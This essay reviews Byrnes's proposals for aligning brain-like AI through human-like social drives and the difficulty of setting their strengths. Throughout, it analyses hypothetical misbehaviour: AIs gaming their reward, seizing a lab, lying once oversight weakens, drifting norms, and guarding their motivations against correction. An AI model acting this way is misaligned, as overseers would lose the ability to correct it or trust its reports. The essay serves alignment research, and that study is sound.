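It is much less clear whether this would also work in a superintelligence, and he argues both sides in his notes. An AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. And if people are honest mainly because they can imagine being caught, the same motive may not keep an agent honest if it is too clever to be caught. People with unchecked power over others often behave badly.

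But Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an opinion he is sure of. So he thinks his motive is pride in being honest and correct, not fear of disapproval. He concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they form in the right way.

Byrnes describes two ways a person might come to take pride in something. One man becomes a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine. Another loves the taste, which leads him to admire other wine lovers and then to see himself through their eyes. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI because an AI can win approval without being honest, and appearing honest is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers the second route, in which an AI that hated being confused and enjoyed understanding things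 might come to take pride in being truthful and clear with others. He concedes that this is a convoluted way to make an AI honest.

The reward must also respond to the right beings. Innate detectors for faces, voices and soft touch probably help people decide whom to feel for, but these detectors make mistakes. Slave owners felt little for the people they enslaved, and small children worry about their teddy bears. Developers could build similar detectors for an AI, but they would also have to find the concepts in its learned model that stand for human emotions and connect them to the reward. An AI with dozens of drives, including a strong one for sympathy, could still do terrible things to people who fell outside its definition of a person.

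### Evidence for the two rewards

Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are hypotheses. Byrnes first proposed the underlying circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) as a sketch of what researchers might look for. He says the idea needs much more work, especially with wiring maps of the brain and other experimental data. As far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

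The loneliness circuits in mice and the patients who felt shame or generosity during brain stimulation make the hypothesis plausible but don't test it. Neither shows that a circuit responds to what someone believes about another person's feelings.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and helped to pass on norms. This behavioral research supports Byrnes's claim that approval is rewarding, but approval could be rewarding without a special circuit, because children could learn to value it from the food and comfort that often come with it.

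An experiment by psychologists at USC Dornsife raises the same doubt about sympathy. Participants came to care more about a person whose happiness had coincided with their own rewards, and they still cared after the rewards stopped, so ordinary learning may be enough to produce some concern for others. Byrnes thinks lasting sympathy needs its own source of reward. His theory predicts that a desire learned this way should fade once it no longer leads to reward, unless an innate drive supports it, so an effect that lasted for months would count against him.

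Psychologists who study pride often link it more to status than to virtue. In *Pride*, Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm (2023) call it the emotional foundation of attaining social rank. If that is its main function, an AI with human-like pride might care more about ranking above people than about being honest with them. Byrnes agrees that the desire for prestige comes largely from Approval Reward, so he needs some way to give an AI pride without the competition for rank.

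Intuition is a poor guide here. Most people find kindness natural and callous exploitation a strange exception. Byrnes discusses these intuitions in connection with Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. If he is right, kindness seems natural to us because we have that drive, so we can't conclude that an AI without it would be kind.

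Byrnes's theory makes one prediction that researchers could check in people. Because the same circuit produces both sympathy and approval rewards, someone with little sympathy should usually care little about approval. People who feel almost nothing for others but badly want to be liked seem to contradict this. Byrnes speculates that some of them feel sympathy without noticing it, or found it so painful that they learned to avoid it. Testing that explanation would require a measure of sympathy that doesn't depend on the person noticing it.

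## Setting the strength of a drive meant to align an AI

If Byrnes is right about Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and developers manage to write both into a brain-like AI, someone would still have to decide how strong to make them relative to the other drives in its reward function, such as curiosity and whatever served the developers' business. An AI that cared about people could still harm them if its curiosity about an experiment on them slightly outweighed that care.

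### Drives to leave out

The easiest strength to choose is zero. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes recommends it for Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, the two drives that concern enemies. Developers could remove both by fixing the innate friend-or-enemy signal at "friend". He isn't worried that such an AI would give in to bullies, because it would feel for the victims and could work out for itself how to stop the bully.

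For alignment, he also sees no use for loneliness, lust, play or the desire to be feared. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* links that last desire to people's pursuit of dominance, and compares it to whatever makes a rat want other rats to roll onto their backs in submission. Byrnes thinks love, which some people say an AI would have to feel for humanity, needs no separate treatment, because the brain probably produces it on much the same principles as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

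A commenter on the notes doubts that friendliness and hostility can be separated so easily. The commenter expects any process that produces one to produce the other, and a more capable system to resist attempts to separate them. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies. If so, developers could copy one group without the other. But an AI without innate spite could still learn to treat someone as an enemy, since strong concern for a victim is a reason to hurt the attacker.

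Byrnes worries that an AI built entirely without a major emotion may misunderstand people. In his account, a person recognizes someone else's feeling partly through a brief, faint version of the same feeling in herself. Innate circuits respond to this faint feeling, and Sympathy Reward depends on it. An AI with no capacity for spite may lack the faint version of it, and so might take a tormentor's pleasure for ordinary happiness and find it rewarding.

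He mentions a few possible remedies, such as including spite at a very low level, including it for only part of the training, or leaving it out and finding another way to detect it. For instance, developers could let the AI watch many videos of people, then locate and label the concepts it has formed for their emotions. He leans toward labeling for identifying emotions in general, but hasn't settled on it. Including a little spite would give developers one more drive whose strength they have to get right.

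### Between too strong and too weak

Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward on its own to lead to something like forcing heroin on people, and he relies on the pride that comes from Approval Reward to prevent this. He then asks whether that pride would hold, and answers with an argument between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides.

The pessimist worries about a version of the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an agent that cannot take one route to its goal takes the closest route still open. An AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible, and also wanted to respect social norms, would not drug anyone today, but it might shift the norms a little each year until people accepted being drugged. The optimist answers that an AI that took pride in respecting people would notice this pattern and object to it too. The pessimist says that the shift need not be deliberate, since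 human customs have changed enormously with hardly any planning. The optimist replies that nobody is in charge of human customs, whereas a single superintelligence could look ahead.

The optimist then goes further and argues that there should be a range of strengths where Sympathy Reward has an important effect without overriding everything else. This is because the AI would pursue pleasure ruthlessly if the reward were arbitrarily strong, and the reward would have no effect if it were arbitrarily weak. The pessimist accepts the argument, though he doesn't consider it airtight, and adds that it's of little help to someone who doesn't know where the range is. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to think the problem unsolvable in principle, but that getting the balance wrong is a real possibility in practice.

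The argument assumes that behavior changes gradually as the drive gets stronger, which depends on how the AI values things. Suppose an AI divides 100 hours between giving people pleasure, *x* hours, and satisfying its curiosity, *y* hours. If each extra hour is worth less than the one before, its total might be

w√x + √y

where *w* is the strength of sympathy. The AI then spends 20 hours on people when *w* is 0.5, 50 hours when *w* is 1, and 80 hours when *w* is 2. This is the middle range the optimist has in mind. But if every hour is worth the same, the total is wx + y, and the AI spends no time on people when *w* is 0.99 and all its time on them when *w* is 1.01. There is almost no middle for the developers to find.

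Even where a middle range exists, the argument doesn't show that any setting in it is good. An AI that drugged a tenth of the population and left everyone else alone would be in that range, because sympathy would have an important effect without overriding the AI's other motives. The argument does rule out the claim that sympathy must either take over or do nothing, but a developer needs to know what the AI would do at a particular setting.

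Humans are better evidence. As the optimist points out, normal people don't force others into machines that supply pleasant experiences, so at least one kind of creature has a workable balance. The pessimist suspects that human culture is slowly heading toward such machines. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes a more general worry, which he says is probably his biggest about this approach. Human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where others can check its power. These conditions might have to last as long as the agent runs, and he doubts developers could provide them for an AI. If he is right, even an exact copy of the human balance could fail.

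The same difficulty arises in setting how much an AI cares about the future. Byrnes would like an AI that tries to understand the dangers of superintelligence and explains the options to people, instead of acting on its own. If it cares too much about the future, it will escape and act on its own. If it cares too little, it won't focus on what is important. He tentatively believes there is a workable level in between, since some people seem to have found it. He also says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse.

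### A toy case

A made-up example shows how a workable range can disappear. Suppose an AI scores each option as

w × (score on the alignment-targeted drive) + (score on its other drives)

and picks the highest total. The other drives include curiosity and whatever its owners reward.

| Option | Alignment-targeted drive | Other drives | Total if *w* = 0.01 | Total if *w* = 1 | Total if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
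| Cooperate | 10 | 2 | 2.1 | 12 | 52 |
| Defect | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exploit | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Game the alignment-targeted drive | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 500 |

If the AI can only cooperate or defect, it cooperates when 10*w* + 2 is more than 8, so *w* has to be above 0.6. A developer might set *w* to 1, see the AI cooperate in every test, and be satisfied.

Then the AI finds an exploit, such as a way to seize a laboratory and run any experiment it likes, which scores 40 on its other drives. Now it cooperates only if 10*w* + 2 is more than 40, so *w* must be above 3.8, and the developer's setting of 1 is far too low. Raising *w* would solve this problem if the developer got another chance. Byrnes expects developers to tune reward functions by switching off an AI that misbehaves, changing something and trying again. He thinks this will work while the AI is weak and then fail catastrophically.

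A high *w* also makes gaming the alignment-targeted drive more attractive. The AI might find that drugged people, or recordings of laughing faces, satisfy the drive ten times as well as real cooperation does. Gaming then beats cooperating if 100*w* is more than 10*w* + 2, so for any *w* above about 0.02. Cooperating beats the exploit only if *w* is above 3.8, so no weight makes the AI prefer cooperation to both. It uses the exploit if *w* is below 0.4 and games the drive if *w* is above 0.4.

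More generally, let S be the highest score that the other drives give to any uncooperative option, and let G be the score of the best trick on the alignment-targeted drive. Cooperation wins if

(S − 2)/10 < w < 2/(G − 10)

and such a *w* exists only if (S − 2)(G − 10) is less than 20. When defecting is the greatest temptation, S is 8, and the developer can tolerate any trick that scores below about 13.3. With the exploit available, S is 40, and a trick that scores 10.6 is enough to leave no workable weight, although it satisfies the drive only 6 percent better than cooperation does. New options can narrow this range but can never widen it. A more capable AI will find more of them, and curiosity makes it look.

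So the developer has to change the scores as well as the weight. If the alignment-targeted drive could never give more than 10, a trick would at best tie with cooperation on that drive and lose by 2 on the others, and any weight above 3.8 would work. But the ceiling has to be set exactly right. With a ceiling of 11, cooperation beats the trick only if *w* is below 2, too low to outweigh the exploit. A drive that responded to how people were really doing, as the AI understood it, would also give the trick a low score, but nobody knows how to build one.

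Another approach is to limit the AI's options. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that motivations are safe if they lead to safe behavior in the situations where an AI actually gets a chance to go rogue. In the toy case, a weight of 1 is good enough if the developers can keep the exploit and the trick out of reach. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals may still find an unblocked strategy compatible with its other motives. The exploit and the trick are the most dangerous options in the example and also the ones a developer is least likely to have thought of.

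We can't tell from these numbers how common such tricks are, and a real system wouldn't have four options with fixed scores. But the example shows that the two extremes can behave as the optimist says even when no setting between them is acceptable.

### Why the strengths are not independent dials

The toy case also assumes that developers can change *w* without affecting anything else. In Byrnes's account of people, the social drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward share their innate circuits, so strengthening those circuits would strengthen both.

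Both rewards also depend on physiological arousal, the bodily reaction to an encounter that feels important. He thinks people want someone's approval more when the stakes feel higher. His nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration, but cared very little about a four-year-old who idolized him. So changing how strongly an AI reacts to people in general would change both how much it sympathizes with them and how much it wants to impress them, perhaps by different amounts.

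The links matter most in Byrnes's two routes to pride. A wine expert who began by admiring wine lovers took what he calls the *person-first* route, and one who began by loving the taste took the *desire-first* route.

On the person-first route, developers could use ordinary video recognition to choose whose approval the AI wanted, but they could not easily control what it did to win that approval. Suppose the chosen person, Hugh, expresses approval 100 times during training, and the AI is honest on perhaps 70 of those occasions. Pleasing Hugh would then predict reward better than being honest would. The AI would probably learn to come across as someone Hugh approves of, and be willing to lie to do it.

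Developers could try to stop the AI's desires from changing further after it had learned to win approval honestly but before it had learned to win it by deception. Byrnes doubts that the AI would learn these in that order, because the impression it makes on people affects what they do next, and a brain-like AI would already be learning to predict what people do.

In the desire-first route, an AI could reach pride in honesty from a dislike of confusion in four steps:

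1. Innate drives make confusion unpleasant and understanding pleasant, with no people involved.
2. The AI meets people, or reads about them, who explain things clearly. Its pleasure in understanding becomes admiration for them.
3. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine that these people think well of it.
4. They would admire clear and truthful explanations, so the AI comes to take pride in giving them.

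In this account, honesty comes from combining a dislike of confusion with Approval Reward. Dislike of confusion does not make an AI safe by itself, since an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid confusion, and Approval Reward alone leads toward pleasing Hugh.

Byrnes also proposes a second mechanism, in which a person's enthusiasm for a subject carries over to the thought of sharing it with others. He used to explain this as a mistaken belief that other people have the same tastes, but now leans toward some kind of interference between thoughts. The difference matters for AI because a clever system would soon correct a false belief, and might then lose its pride in honesty. He says he is still quite uncertain about this and would like to settle it.

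He gives no formula for how the drives combine, but a simple one illustrates the problem for developers. Let *a* be the strength of Approval Reward and *c* the strength of the dislike of confusion. Suppose the AI wants to be liked with strength *a* and takes pride in honesty with strength *a* × *c*. If *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the AI cares twice as much about being liked as about being honest. Tripling *a* triples both motivations, so their ratio stays the same. Raising *c* to 2 makes the AI care twice as much about being honest as about being liked.

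Strengthening this AI's dislike of confusion, a drive that has nothing to do with people, would therefore make it more honest with them. But that drive is close to curiosity, which competed with the alignment-targeted drive in the toy case. If the dislike of confusion were very strong, the AI might experiment on people against their will, even if it reported what it learned honestly. Sympathy would have to be strong enough to prevent this, and strengthening sympathy would bring back the risk that the AI forces pleasure on people.

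Other people's behavior also affects the result. Byrnes thinks people learn how good it is to be around someone compassionate, and that this leads them to take pride in being compassionate themselves. An AI with the same drives at the same strengths might never develop this pride if it gained nothing from anyone's compassion.

He is unsure whether to trust any of this. He worries that such a convoluted scheme might not survive new technologies, unprecedented power and an AI that could modify itself. He also sees reason for optimism, because nobody would have thought of the scheme without the human example, and a simpler one may yet be found.

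### What human personality could reveal

People differ in how much they care about status, honesty or other people's suffering. If the strengths of innate drives cause these differences, evolution has already produced many settings, and researchers can see how the adults turned out. *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series by the pseudonymous psychology blogger Slime Mold Time Mold, proposes such a theory. It compares each drive to a "governor", a device that works like a thermostat, and holds that an important part of personality is how strong each governor is and where it is set. Someone with a very weak status governor would seem almost blind to status. Byrnes is also interested in innate drives but thinks the series got the details wrong.

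He is trying to reconcile the research on personality with his theory of social drives. He compares the genes that set the strengths of drives to an AI's source code, and an adult's character to the trained system. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs should be able to as well. But some people are helping and others are making things worse, so developers need to know which drive strengths produce which kind of person.

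He has already used his theory to make one guess of this sort, that people whose bodies react weakly to events should tend to have a strong desire for status relative to their compassion. He thinks these people include extraverts and thrill-seekers. He hasn't checked the guess and doesn't regard it as a strong prediction.

It is difficult to infer drives from character. *Motivation and Personality* says that inferring motives from personality has been "something of a dark art" in psychology. It starts from the Big Five, the standard list of broad traits such as extraversion and openness to experience, which describes how people differ but doesn't explain why. One person may be scrupulously honest because she fears being caught, another because she wants admiration, and a third because she hates confusion. A questionnaire might give all three the same score, though only the third person's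 motive is on Byrnes's preferred route.

Choices also show only the relative strengths of drives, because doubling every drive would double each option's total and leave a person's choices unchanged. And each choice only puts a limit on a drive's strength. In the toy case, cooperating rather than defecting shows that a person's *w* is above 0.6, but only turning down the exploit shows that it is above 3.8. The most informative evidence therefore comes from the few people who have had great power over others. Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, though opponents whom Lee's government detained without trial might have disagreed.

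Heritability could show whether inherited settings matter at all. *Heritability* (2025), also by Byrnes, discusses what twin and adoption studies can establish and the limits of the usual "ACE" model. This model divides the variation in a trait into a part due to genes (A), a part due to the environment that siblings share (C), and everything else (E). Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so the simplest estimate is

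A = 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is how closely identical twins resemble each other on the trait, measured as a correlation, and r₂ is the same for fraternal twins. If the correlations for some trait were 0.5 and 0.3, genes would account for 0.4 of the variation, shared environment for 0.1 and everything else for 0.5. The estimate goes wrong if genes interact in complicated ways, or if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones.

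Twin studies generally find that genes have a substantial influence and family environment a small one. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* gives typical estimates for adult IQ of about 60 percent genetic and 40 percent unpredictable, with hardly any effect of parenting. The title refers to a dispute that began when researchers found that the genes they could identify explained much less than the twin studies implied.

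Results like these support Byrnes's belief that genes strongly influence adult motivations, though he says culture matters too. They provide much less evidence about the strength of any drive. Heritability measures differences between people, so a drive equally strong in everyone would have a heritability of zero, even if it were entirely innate and very powerful. Heritability also depends on the range of environments in the study. Most twins grow up in ordinary families, and an AI's upbringing could differ from theirs far more than one family differs from another.

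The project may also have too little existing research to build on. A commenter who looked into it found little work connecting personality with genes or the brain and warned Byrnes that he might be starting nearly from scratch, but still called the idea the most promising in some ways. In September 2026, Byrnes added a note to *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025) saying that he had been working on the project but hadn't gotten very far yet.

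## How the balance of drives changes as the system learns

Even if developers found the right strengths for an AI's drives, those strengths might not stay right. A brain-like AI would keep learning for as long as it ran, and would meet situations its drives were never tuned for. This has happened to people, whose brains evolved before birth control, ice cream and video games existed. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes points out that people created these new options themselves.

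People can learn without receiving new data. Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics because they can think of ideas, judge which ones make sense and build on those. An AI with the same abilities could go far beyond human knowledge, and nobody would have tested its motivations there.

Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities leap ahead of its good behavior, as human abilities leapt ahead of the drives that evolution gave us. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. As Byrnes summarizes him, humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on so many ideas, and language models can already do that. Byrnes replies that judging ideas and building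 on them matter as much as passing them on, although he too finds evolution a poor analogy for training an AI. Changing motivations are a problem whether or not abilities leap, because abilities that grow slowly also lead to new situations.

### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning that continue throughout a person's life. One improves knowledge and plans. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda knows something new but wants the same things as before. The other uses rewards from innate drives to change what the person wants. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again. Byrnes calls this second process "sculpting" desires, meaning learned motivations.

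Sculpting makes an agent's motivations fit its reward function more and more closely, including any mistakes in the function. Suppose again that an AI gains 1 from each lie and loses 5 if someone catches the lie. At first its overseers catch half of its lies, so a lie is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 on average, and the AI learns to value lying at −1.5. Later it becomes a better liar and they catch only one lie in 20, so the average lie is worth 0.75. If the AI still lies occasionally and corrects its estimate by half the error each time, the value rises from −1.5 to about −0.4 and then to about 0.2. After two corrections it wants to lie, although its drives have not changed. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*.

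The developers could instead stop the updates while the value was still −1.5. The AI would then keep disliking lies, but only the kinds it knew at the time, such as telling an overseer something false. It might later discover that it could mislead people by choosing which true facts to report. Whether its old dislike covered this would depend on how its idea of a lie had developed since, which the developers could not easily predict. Byrnes calls stopping too soon *under-sculpting*, and he thinks its main danger is that concepts shift in this way.

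Both problems occur in people. Someone who takes up smoking comes to want something that harms him, because nicotine reshapes his desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want his desires to change like that. The opposite problem could arise for a woman who gave up meat at fifteen because she hated the killing of animals. At forty she can buy meat grown from cells, without any animal dying for it. Her aversion was to "meat", an idea that combined flesh with killing, and the new product separates the two. If her feelings could no longer change, she might go on refusing it even though her original objection didn't apply.

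In practice she would probably imagine eating the new meat and notice how she felt. An AI without human social instincts could not do this, and Byrnes thinks people overlook the difference. To us, "human flourishing" partly means "good", so when we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we consult all our moral feelings. That makes the concept seem to cover new cases easily, but an AI would have only the concept, without those feelings to consult.

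This affects one of Byrnes's own proposals, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), in which developers find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI, turn it into a very strong desire and limit later updates. Byrnes argued there that the AI would not deceive itself about whether people were flourishing, just as he wouldn't respond to a villain's threat to blow up the moon by making himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A reader replied that humans deceive themselves like this all the time. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan.

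A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is more hopeful about concepts, noting that Anthropic's Claude models already reason carefully about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from training. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, but he attributes this mostly to their imitating people, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to do.

There may be no safe amount of updating between the two extremes. Another commenter points out that an AI can have both problems at once. The lying AI could learn that some of its old lies were now rewarded, while its idea of a lie still left out the newest ways of misleading people. A comment on *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025) recommends a method for keeping an AI useful while letting people shut it down, but the method works only if the AI optimizes its reward. Such an AI should have its motivations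 sculpted as much as possible, but any mistake in the reward function would then directly affect its behavior.

### When the AI controls its own updates

Developers may not get to choose how much an AI's motivations keep updating. An AI that understood how its motivations change could avoid experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. It could also edit its own learning rate, which is far easier than brain surgery. Byrnes expects any agent that cares about the distant future to protect its motivations by default. For example, someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because his project would suffer.

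This would help if the AI already had good motivations and would be disastrous if it didn't. The result would also be hard to predict, because the AI would preserve whatever it wanted when it became able to protect its motivations, and that could depend on the order of its experiences or even on chance. If the lying AI learned to edit itself while it still valued lying at −1.5, it might keep that dislike permanently, but if it learned to do so after two more lies, it might protect its liking for lies instead.

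Byrnes doesn't think agents must always resist changes to their desires. People are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and say that they have grown older and wiser. He admits that a cynic would say they are just making the best of something they can't prevent. One commenter doubts that the example applies to an AI much cleverer than any person, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

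### Why fewer updates do not produce kindness

In 2025 Byrnes thought that pausing some learning updates might be part of what makes people kind. In his account, a learned detector for other people changes only when innate circuits register a face, a voice or a touch. At other times it still responds to thoughts of people but doesn't learn. Someone who gets away with cheating an absent friend therefore doesn't learn that the friend's feelings don't count. The AI in the example lacks this protection, because every undetected lie changes what it wants.

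The 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* keeps the earlier account of the detector but withdraws the general link between fewer updates and kindness, because paused updates by themselves lead to phobias and a dislike of risk. For example, if the thought of a spider frightens someone, the fright seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, so the fear may persist through thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders.

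Pausing learning preserves whatever an agent already feels. If the AI stopped updating while it valued lying at −1.5, it would have something like a phobia of lying, caused by earlier punishments, but it still wouldn't care about the person it deceived.

### Fixed values or drifting values

In the same notes, Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about values. If developers permanently fix an AI's present values, such as its opposition to torture, they leave no room for moral progress, and the values may break down when technology and knowledge change radically. If they don't fix any values, nobody can predict what the AI will want later. An AI with the fixed values of 1700 might have defended slavery, and an AI with no fixed values might come to accept it.

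Byrnes finds it intuitively unacceptable to build an AI whose values could drift, but also to build one whose values are fixed. He describes rejecting one approach after another for one of these reasons, until he felt that the whole problem had no solution. He no longer takes this discomfort as proof that it has none, because human societies face the same choice with or without AI.

If he has to choose, he mostly favors letting both updates and values keep changing, partly because human societies already work this way. His preferred AI would also begin by studying the situation and advising people, so it could think about some of the changes before they happened. This would only partly help, because rigorous philosophy could change the AI's concepts without any new technology. He also hopes the AI would look ahead and protect the values that mattered most to it.

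The comparison with human societies is weaker than it looks, because billions of people change their minds in different directions and can resist one another's mistakes. A single very powerful AI would face no such resistance, and it would use its foresight to protect its mistaken values as well as its good ones.

One commenter on the notes suggests building an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would end, so that it could reject a change that would lead to torture. The commenter warns that the AI should not also refuse to lose some arbitrary concept it happened to start with, and suggests giving it decent initial values and some commitment to deferring to human feedback.

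*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a related case for deference. It argues that agreement between Claude and people about what is good in today's world offers little assurance about what a more capable Claude would find if it searched hard for improvements. Similarly, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is probably not the best player. In the constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, Anthropic also asks models to defer to people while nobody can yet verify the models' values. But deference has to survive further learning too, so it doesn't escape the dilemma.

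### Bending the norms

The balance could shift, for example, if a motivation to bring about some outcome slowly weakens the norms that restrain it. Byrnes's optimist relies on the AI's pride in respecting people to stop it from nudging society toward forced bliss.

The pessimist then accuses the optimist of being inconsistent, because pride was supposed to be safe since it concerns present conduct, but the optimist now wants it to protect the distant future as well. The optimist answers that Approval Reward produces desires about both, and that an AI might see treating people well today and helping them toward a good future as parts of the same life story. The pessimist objects that the two will still conflict sometimes, and that nothing guarantees that concern for the future will be strong enough. The optimist claims only that the plan might work.

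The outcome depends on whether the AI's respect for norms covers its own long-term effect on them. Suppose norms fall on a scale from 0, where they are today, to 100, where people accept forced bliss. An AI refuses to go more than 2 points beyond what people currently accept, but each time it goes that far, people get used to it within a year. In 50 years it reaches 100 without breaking its rule. If it measured every action against today's norms, it would stop at 2, but it would also resist changes to those norms that were real improvements. It could instead object only to changes it caused, but an AI that talked to millions of people would influence almost every norm.

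One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a more general reason for pessimism. Someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage thinks of wearing a mask. His dislike of the smell gives him no reason to reject this plan, because the mask blocks the smell. Similarly, a dislike of misleading people that acts only in the moment won't stop an AI from planning ahead so that it never feels that dislike. A preference about the whole course of events would count against such a plan. If the commenter is right, long-term motivations have an advantage over those tied to particular contexts, even if the context-specific ones start with more weight.

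### Honesty when nobody can check

Another danger is that an AI might be honest because it could be caught lying, and the chance of that shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. The optimist again relies on pride to keep the AI honest. The pessimist accepts that pride may work for a while, but thinks it needs regular experience of real approval and shame, since people who live without company often go badly wrong.

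The optimist suggests finding out why people need such contact and then building an AI that doesn't. The pessimist doubts this is possible. If other people's reactions keep training the AI's pride, the AI can learn to get those reactions by deceit, but if the training stops, the pride may lose its connection to what people value.

The pride could therefore last if the AI's own belief about whether it has been honest is enough to sustain it, but if it needs other people's real reactions, it will weaken as the AI learns to control those reactions. Fear of being caught is not a substitute, because a ruthless AI with that fear would wait until it had a very good plan.

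It is unclear how many people would stay honest without any checks. A commenter worries that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button in Byrnes's thought experiment, even when it would destroy a planet of aliens. The commenter thinks people behave well more because they depend on others and fear punishment than because of social instincts. In the commenter's view, the worst abuses, such as the colonization of Africa, came from states that nobody could punish. Byrnes largely agrees, and uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible, not common.

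### Caring about the wrong beings

The balance could also shift if sympathy attached to the wrong targets, even if it stayed just as strong. An AI might feel nothing for some people, or might give teddy bears resources that people needed. Byrnes's notes contain material for both his optimist and his pessimist on this point, though he doesn't write a debate between them about it.

One reason for hope is that ordinary machine learning can already recognize faces and speech, which developers could use to tune an AI to care about people in particular. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to. But learning can change whom we care about even if the innate detectors stay the same. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because admired friends do. Byrnes also speculates that until some time between about 1300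 and 800 BC, adults in the ancient Near East responded to realistic statues as if the statues were alive. Mesopotamians fed their idols, dressed them and took them to visit other idols.

A learning AI would encounter many new things that its person detector could misclassify. If the detector kept learning from faces and voices, lifelike characters on screens could teach the AI to care about software at people's expense. If the detector stopped learning, it might fail to recognize people who communicated in a new way. The outcome depends mainly on whether the signal that trains the detector continues to track people as the world changes.

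Mistakes can be a matter of degree. One commenter on the notes imagines concern that fades with geographical or ideological distance. Suppose an AI must choose between helping one person at distance 1 and 1,000 people at distance 10. If its concern falls with the square of the distance, the 1,000 people count for 10 in total and the one person for 1. If it falls with the fourth power, the 1,000 people count for only 0.1, and the AI helps the one person.

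Another commenter gives culture more credit than innate drives for widening people's concern, arguing that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and that it took moral argument to extend compassion much further. Byrnes replies that such arguments succeed by appealing to innate feelings such as compassion, and that nobody campaigns about things that don't, such as whether a tree has an even number of leaves. He also thinks people absorb culture because their drives make them want to. Both could be right, in which case whom an AI cared about would depend partly on its surroundings. Byrnes accepts that developers must design the training environment together with the reward function. But the AI will eventually learn in the real world, which they can't design.

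### Evidence from further training

No brain-like AI exists, so no experiment has followed one through years of learning. But some research has tracked how language models' values change during training. *Value Drifts* (2025) examines two stages that follow initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

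Supervised fine-tuning largely settled which values the model expressed. Later preference optimization with widely used datasets changed them little or not at all, probably because the better and worse answers in those datasets expressed similar values. Preference optimization did shift the model's values when the signals were stronger. According to *Value Drifts*, a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues found that the pattern holds for safety more broadly.

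These results suggest that early values can last when later training doesn't push against them, but not that they would survive if it did. In the lying example, the value changed because a successful lie brought more reward than the AI expected. Values can also weaken without a deliberate push, since further training on harmless data sometimes erodes a language model's safety training.

The study is only a loose comparison for brain-like AI. Its models learned from data researchers chose, and the study measured the positions they took in text. A brain-like AI would choose many of its own experiences, and what it wanted would affect what it learned next.
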